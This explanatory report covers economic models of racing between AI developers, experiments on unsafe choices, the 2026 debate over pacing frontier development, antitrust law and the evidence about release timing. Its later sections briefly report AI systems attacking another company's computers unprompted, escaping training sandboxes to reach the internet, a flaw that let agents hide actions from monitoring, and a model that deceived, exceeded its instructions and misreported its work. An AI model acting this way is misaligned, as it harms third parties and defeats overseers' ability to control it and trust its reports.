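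For a single firm, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent, of which 0.25 comes from getting its money sooner and 2.5 from being more likely to win the prize. If it slows down alone, it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if the safety benefit of all three delaying by a month is worth at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent.

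If a common rule slows all three firms together, no firm falls behind another. A month of delay then costs only 0.25 per cent, and the industry gets the full reduction in danger. The firms would want to keep slowing down until the value of another month of delay had fallen to 0.25 per cent.

Gan also calculates what would happen if each firm still chose for itself but a lottery decided which one got the prize. The firms would have no reason to rush to win it, though each would still ignore the danger it created for the others.

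| | Compute used for stronger models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row is best for the three firms. It leaves out harm to anyone else, so even selfish firms would choose to take almost four times as long if they could act together.

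Replacing the race with a lottery removes 63 of the 69 points of risk that separate racing from the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. But if each firm first had to count all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and removing the prize after that would account for only 39 per cent of the original gap. The prize's share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two motives, because they multiply each other. The average over both orders is 65 per cent.

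#### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes as a scenario rather than an estimate. Gan also assumes that racing firms use half their compute for stronger models, and sets the value of an early lead so that they choose that share. At that value, a firm a year ahead of two equally matched rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize instead of 33 per cent. The model can therefore be used to work out how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it isn't evidence that firms will race this fast.

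Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then cuts the risk to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69. The prize explains 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 per cent if Gan removes it second, for an average of 44 per cent. At this level of danger, firms therefore race mainly because they ignore the harm to each other.

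Below about 12 per cent, the calibration fails altogether. A month of delay would then be worth so little that firms would use more than half their compute for stronger models even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates are not specifically about development at full speed, which should be riskier, but they suggest that many researchers would find the main scenario too pessimistic.

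#### One careful firm, or none with a secret

A firm that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three firms keeps to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, its two rivals reduce their share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the reduction the rule would achieve. Here the careful firm makes its rivals a little more careful, but if the prize were smaller, modest restraint by one firm would make the others speed up.

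Gan also finds that the firms would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published every discovery about capabilities. No firm could then get ahead, so research would not improve its chance of the prize. A firm's research would also advance all three firms together, so each would take account of the full danger. In practice, a firm could publish late or withhold its best ideas, which would restore some of the reward for speed. Foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out, could also read the publications.

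Gan's results on the number of firms are closer to those of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors than to Polborn's, even though each new firm in Gan's model brings its own compute. Two firms use 11 per cent of their compute for stronger models and face a 53 per cent risk, while four use 95 per cent, the most allowed, and face an 81 per cent risk.

### What people and language models do in a race

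The theories assume that firms calculate what is profitable. Two experiments in 2026 tested how people and AI models play a simplified race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and asked each to choose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more points in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it.

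Only winners and tied players faced the risk of a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in different versions of the game. In a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61, 27 or 7 points each, depending on the maximum risk.

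Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. A separate measure of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so in the previous round, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the most detailed analysis. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because it was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

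Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that fear of falling behind drives unsafe choices more than a taste for risk does. This resembles the fear of missing out in the two-firm model, but they found it by searching for patterns after the original predictions had failed, so it still needs a new experiment to confirm it. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment can't show how much competition itself increased unsafe choices. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people.

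Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to up to five players. They tested seven model endpoints, which are specific model versions that a program can query. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether the models understood the game. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their potential winnings. Rewording the game or relabelling the choices, with the rules unchanged, could also alter what a model did later.

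The models had no common strategy. Some chose Unsafe about equally often but responded differently to an opponent's move or to being behind. Adding players did not steadily increase or reduce unsafe choices. Pham and colleagues call their results exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested. A model that can't keep track of the score is poor evidence of how a company would behave, so the experiment is more useful as a warning to researchers who want to replace human participants with AI.

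### Safety work that does not slow a firm down

In most of these models, a firm has to give up speed to gain safety. But even in a race, a firm would do safety work that improves its product, like the training that turned raw language models into useful assistants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will lead firms to spend a good deal on guarding against many types of accident.

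The objection is much weaker for catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also argues that frontier developers neglect research into rare and extreme risks because the race for the market makes them focus on the short term. A final test before release takes time, however much it improves the product, and a rival can use that time to release first.

A free safety technique can even make a disaster more likely. Suppose each fast firm in the game for a prize of 100 added 30 points of risk, which is above the limit of 28. Both firms would be careful, and the risk would be 2 per cent. If engineers then discovered a free technique that reduced the added risk to 20 points, each firm would again do better by going fast. Both would do so, and the risk would rise to 42 per cent.

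In Gan's model, firms respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels only part of the benefit. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and firms did not change their speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. Because firms raise the share of compute for stronger models from 50 to 61 per cent, the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

A rule that made every firm spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 per cent, would reduce the risk to 54 per cent. The firms would put all their remaining compute into stronger models and leave none for customers. They can do this because Gan does not count what customers pay during the race. A company that needs that money to pay for its compute would have to move at least some of the compute for the extra safety research from its work on stronger models, so the rule might slow it down more than Gan's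 figures suggest.

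## When rival firms would slow down without being forced

In many models of an AI race, each firm decides only once how careful to be. Real developers compete for years, watch one another and can change speed at any time. A firm that can respond to its rival may be willing to slow down if it expects the rival to do the same.

### A race that either firm can stop

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest possible). Its capability, A, is the total of its past progress. The safety threshold, X, is the most capability that existing safety methods and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed g, below 1, so a firm that stays at full speed will eventually exceed it.

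Let D be the amount by which the more capable firm exceeds the threshold. The hazard is then:

- zero if D ≤ 0
- λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀, which may be zero, is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ(D) is further danger that never falls as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where Aⱼ is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

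Neither firm counts harm to anyone else. If they did, Fudenberg and Koh note, restraint would be easier to sustain.

### Three levels of danger

Suppose that each firm's progress at full speed raises its own profit by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. Safety advances at half that speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. (These figures come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, taking their unit of time to be ten years.) To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold.

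Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and by 5 per cent if both pace themselves, staying level with the safety threshold. Pacing together therefore lowers growth by 5 percentage points, and is worthwhile if the hazard from racing is above 5 per cent a year. A leader that slows down alone loses more, because its own progress adds 10 per cent a year instead of 20 and its rival doesn't slow down in return. It would slow down alone only if the hazard were above 10 per cent a year.

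The two limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh compare these limits with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

The table shows the leader's expected future profits on either side of the limits, measured in years of its current profit. The leader is at the safety threshold, one year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it slows to the pace of safety, the rival catches up in two years.

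| Hazard from racing | Leader keeps racing | Leader slows, rival never does | Leader slows, rival slows once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.35 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| 9% a year | 3.45 | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| 12% a year | 3.13 | 3.22 | 3.70 |

The leader races at 3 per cent whatever it expects its rival to do, but at 12 per cent it slows down even if the rival never does.

At 9 per cent, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. If it expects the rival to slow down, slowing is worth 3.70 and racing only 3.45. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing is worth 3.40 and racing is better. Either expectation can prove correct, so the same two firms, facing the same danger, could end up racing or slowing down. Both would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring that about just by slowing first.

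The firms can sustain the better outcome with a threat. Each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, but races forever after any breach. The threat is believable in the middle region because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Restraint also depends on how far behind safety already is. Firms above the threshold have to stop and wait for safety to catch up, and the models they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. With a hazard of 9 per cent, two equally capable firms would wait if this took up to about fifteen months. If it took longer, they would race on.

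Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two limits would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 2 and 4 per cent, because the firms would give up less growth by waiting for safety. But a technique that only made capabilities above the threshold less dangerous could move the firms from pacing back to racing, like the free technique in the game for a prize of 100.

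### What rivals cannot see

A firm can respond only to progress that it knows about, and developers often use a model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the progress. A firm that exceeds the safe pace can race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't eliminate.

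In the numerical example, if the hazard is 6 per cent, the firms can sustain pacing only when the delay is shorter than about ten and a half months. At 7 per cent, the limit is about two years. Above 10 per cent, they can sustain pacing with any delay, and below 5 per cent they cannot sustain it even with a short one. But the AI business moves much faster than the example. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the limit of ten and a half months would shrink to about one month.

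In the race that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled, by contrast, knowing rivals' abilities made a disaster more likely. Their teams choose a level of safety once and even a tiny lead wins everything, so a team that knows its rivals' abilities learns only how much safety it has to give up to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning and each can speed up if the other does, so they can use information to reward restraint and punish a breach. Openness is therefore more likely to help while firms can still respond to each other, and more likely to do harm when close rivals are making a final choice about a prize only one can win.

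Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive made the same suggestion in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

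He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to the company, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

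Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, the commitment could still help, because rivals are more likely to slow down if they can trust an outsider's account of what Anthropic is doing.

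Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply did not endorse any particular policy. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

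Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also extend how long rivals can't see a firm's progress. It also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model OpenAI had not released.

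Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not endorse the proposal. He argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That argument is much weaker for disasters that mainly harm people who are not customers.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the third step, were hostile. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The two countries did agree on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

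### What happened by December

In November Altman described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war". According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he called this "a bad thing" and said it was a time for more caution. His description resembles the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms race because they don't know what their rivals will do, even though they would rather slow down. But it doesn't show that the industry is in that region, because a firm that would race whatever its rivals did could also complain about the race.

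Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that since his first essay Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) from November to January 2027. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its security and safety work by then. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

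Anthropic also began testing a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it can use the model for safety work. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

A six-week delay is a real concession if rivals are close. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic kept releasing models too, including two on 9 November, so customers would not have noticed any slowdown.

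A more serious objection, from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training starts. Tech Trenches accepts that something in the schedule moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But a delay that rivals can't observe gives them little reason to delay as well.

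Gan's model suggests that even if rivals believe a company's delay is real, it may do little unless they copy it. OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the July attack, so its caution may have come more from its own accident than from Anthropic's example.

Amodei says good practices also spread through hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks her to tell the companies she turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this account, and the White House Accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. But admitting evaluators costs a company much less than a long delay, so the spread of that practice is weak evidence that rivals would also copy a slowdown.

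Amodei admits that his approach works best when Anthropic leads, and that its lead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI as well as towards better practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate. He also writes that evaluators are not getting all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, much of each firm's progress remains hidden from the others.

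### Whether antitrust law forbids a slowdown

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need an agreement, because each responds to what it sees the other do. Amodei's second step does require an agreement, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids firms from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat agreements between competitors in two ways. They condemn some, such as price fixing, without examining the effects. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to slow development could count as a limit on output. If a court decided that it had no other purpose, the agreement would fall into the first group, and a safety argument probably wouldn't save it. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research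 very differently if each firm still set its own timetable.

Lawyers quoted in Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* disagree about the antitrust risk. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers got themselves into trouble by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose.

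Cooperation on a worthy aim can go wrong. Several carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers would run a similar risk if they agreed on a maximum amount of safety work rather than a minimum.

US antitrust authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even where the fear has no good legal basis. He suggests that lawmakers and regulators clarify which forms of cooperation they allow. The forms he discusses include joint testing, sharing incident reports, and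 a pause that begins if a model crosses an agreed danger threshold.

Four subscribers to AI assistants sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now known) on 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay. They allege an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and a court order against the agreement. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

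According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow for safety, but they object to powerful companies arranging the slowdown among themselves. Altman had said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work on safety. That may be true of evaluators or joint research but not of a shared limit on speed.

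A firm that delays a model on its own has not made an agreement with its rivals, and praising a rival's essay does not by itself create one. But in the middle region, firms need to convince each other that they will slow down, and a court could treat their assurances as evidence of a conspiracy. A limit set by law would avoid this problem.

### Whether restraint protects the leaders

A slowdown could also suit the leading companies. If every developer slowed down, each could move some of its research compute to paying customers without falling behind. Profits might then rise even if the slowdown didn't improve safety.

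David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and says their request for an antitrust exemption is a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also consider the request a ruse, though they propose another way to organise talks about safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

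The danger can be real even if the companies have a financial motive, and even the lawsuit does not claim that they invented their safety concerns. Amodei says that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. The law he proposes would leave existing liability in place and cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would avoid its costs. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, replies that rules written for firms with large legal departments let those firms shape the rules and keep others out.

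A slowdown preserves the leader's advantage if every firm has to slow down equally, but not if the leader waits while its rival catches up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and a similar law would delay the leading company most. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to frontier models that are much more capable than before. If regulators compared each model with the best one on the market, firms that were behind could catch up without waiting, but if they compared it with the same firm's previous model, those firms would have to wait too.

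## How competition has shaped release dates

A mandatory waiting period is useful only if companies would otherwise release too soon. Theoretical models of a race between companies predict that they would. But companies seldom publish the release dates they originally planned, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a company changed its date because of a rival.

### What would show that a rival moved a release

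The best evidence that competition shaped a release date is a document or sworn testimony in which someone with authority at the company gives a competitor as the reason for the date. A shortened test schedule is also evidence, although better tools can also shorten testing. A launch just before or after a rival's proves very little by itself. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists so many launches by OpenAI's competitors that every day from 9 to 18 November was within two days of one.

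The evidence that competition shaped a release date is strong if documents or named insiders connect the date to a rival, moderate if several unnamed insiders do, and weak if the only connection is the timing.

A firm's decision to withhold a model can also be evidence against the claim that firms are racing to release. The evidence is stronger if waiting was expensive and the firm had no commercial reason to wait.

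### Bing and GPT-4o

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. Within days the Bing chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges.

In an internal email that The New York Times later published in part, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later, because the first firm to start might win in the long run. Microsoft's anxiety about falling behind seems to have begun earlier. In a 2019 email, which the court released during the US government's antitrust case against Google, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned that the company was years behind in machine learning.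 Microsoft first invested in OpenAI the month after Scott's email.

The two emails are strong evidence that rivalry made Microsoft hurry. But neither shows that Microsoft had planned a later launch or dropped a test, so the evidence that rivalry changed the launch date is weak.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The Wall Street Journal then reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference. The evidence is moderate because these accounts came mostly from unnamed employees.

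In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that Sam Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, reducing months of planned safety testing to a week. Internal records proving this would be strong evidence, but a complaint contains only one side's allegations. Newspapers had also published the one-week figure a year earlier, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm it.

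### Shorter tests and late reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside testers now had days to examine new models instead of the months they once had. The sources blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

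Automation could explain some of the change. A computer can run thousands of known tests overnight, but it helps less when nobody yet knows what to look for. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A tester with a few days would probably have missed them. The evidence that competition shortened the tests is moderate, since it depends on several anonymous insiders.

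Developers have also published safety reports after releasing the models they describe. These reports, often called system cards or model cards, explain which tests a developer ran and what it found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

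A test report published after a model's release is weak evidence that the firm rushed its testing, because a firm can finish testing before it finishes writing. But the delay means outsiders cannot object until customers already have the model. Not all reports were late in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day of the release.

### The code red

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to very good reviews. Two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which several news organisations obtained. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

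The memo is strong evidence that a rival changed OpenAI's priorities, but the evidence that competition moved the release date is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who asked for more time to improve GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the model but was not the reason it came out that week. The dispute was about product quality, not safety tests. The most obvious cost of hurrying was delayed advertising revenue.

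### Promises that depend on rivals

Competition has also changed what companies promise to do before a release. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe enough to develop and release. Under the revision, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI explained the clause as a response to changes among frontier developers and attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism.

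The argument for such a clause is strongest when the danger is misuse by customers. If a rival already sells a model that will help anyone make a weapon, a criminal refused by OpenAI can use the rival's model instead. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent little harm, as in Polborn's model, where the least careful firm determines the risk for everyone.

The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the AI system's own behaviour, as in the attack on Hugging Face. If a rival's model had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster by itself, a second model with the same independent risk would raise the total to almost 4 per cent. A developer that copied its rival's carelessness would therefore nearly double the danger.

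#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic had made a stricter promise in its earlier policy, which committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. According to Semafor, if a model reached a particular threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaces that promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The strictest apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The table shows when Anthropic must delay.

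| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
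| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | Nothing further | No |

The last row follows from the other three and may also describe the usual state of the industry. The leading US developers are so close together that Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up, and one careless competitor is enough to rule out the second row. In the last row's situation, Anthropic can still choose to wait, but its policy doesn't require it to.

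Anthropic's main reason for changing the promise was that a careful developer that pauses alone may let careless ones take the lead. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement that Firstpost quotes, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is strong evidence that rivalry changed the promise, because the company gives rivalry as the reason. It does not show that Anthropic released any model earlier as a result.

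*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also took on new duties to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months and to set public safety goals, though the goals are not binding. A July version of the policy kept the appendix on competitors.

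A promise to be careful if others are careful could in principle help firms get out of a race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But it works only if firms can see what their rivals are doing, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its rivals are being careful.

In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argues that the companies are to blame for the race because they spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Axios also describes how quickly a competitor can step in. The US Department of Defense cut its use of Claude after Anthropic refused to allow certain military uses, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. But Claude rose to the top of Apple's download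 charts in the following days, so customers may have rewarded Anthropic for refusing.

### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Developers also held models back in several cases that year. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It wanted defenders to repair the flaws before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

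Of the 2026 cases, this one probably set the developer back the most, since four months is longer than the usual gap between leading developers. However, Amodei is our only source for how much of its lead Anthropic lost, and the company's revenue grew quickly in the meantime.

A shortage of compute could explain part of the restriction. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, so a large new model would have taken machines away from the older ones. But it could have dealt with a shortage by raising prices or limiting use, without choosing customers for their work on security. A shortage also would not explain why Anthropic later let anyone buy Claude Fable 5.2 but sold Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass a check. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as TecAdmin explains, and it costs the same to use.

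Fear of lawsuits is a more plausible explanation for the restriction, because criminals could have used an unrestricted Mythos against thousands of companies. Publicity may also have been a motive, since a developer that calls its model too dangerous for general sale also tells customers that the model is powerful. Neither motive would make the restriction less useful to the people it protected, but both make it weaker evidence that Anthropic would make a similar sacrifice if nobody were watching.

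### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack on Hugging Face, and again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached another company's chatbot. The September pause covered the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both resumed on 1 October.

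If the next-best developer is three months behind, an eleven-day pause uses up at most about an eighth of the lead. OpenAI also kept some of its machines running during the pause. It used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search for ways out of its training systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave them some form of internet access. OpenAI then decided to train its frontier models without any internet access, a restriction that will last much longer than the pause.

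OpenAI had good reasons to stop even without a wider concern for safety. It has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each could bring legal claims or bad publicity. Continuing to train in a system that a model had just escaped would have made any later claim harder to defend against. The pause therefore shows that a serious accident can interrupt a race for eleven days, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without an accident.

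Outsiders could not confirm how much the pause achieved. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

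### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI also complained about how the model described its own work to users.

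OpenAI released a better successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it. OpenAI lost some sales in the meantime, but probably not many. It had launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September, the day after the news of the cancellation, and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price.

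A commercial explanation also fits this case fairly well. Businesses do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it has done, so withholding such a model resembles an ordinary decision about product quality. OpenAI was also raising money from investors at the time, having postponed its share sale. A shortage of compute explains the decision less well, because OpenAI gave specific test results as its reason and replaced the model within weeks.

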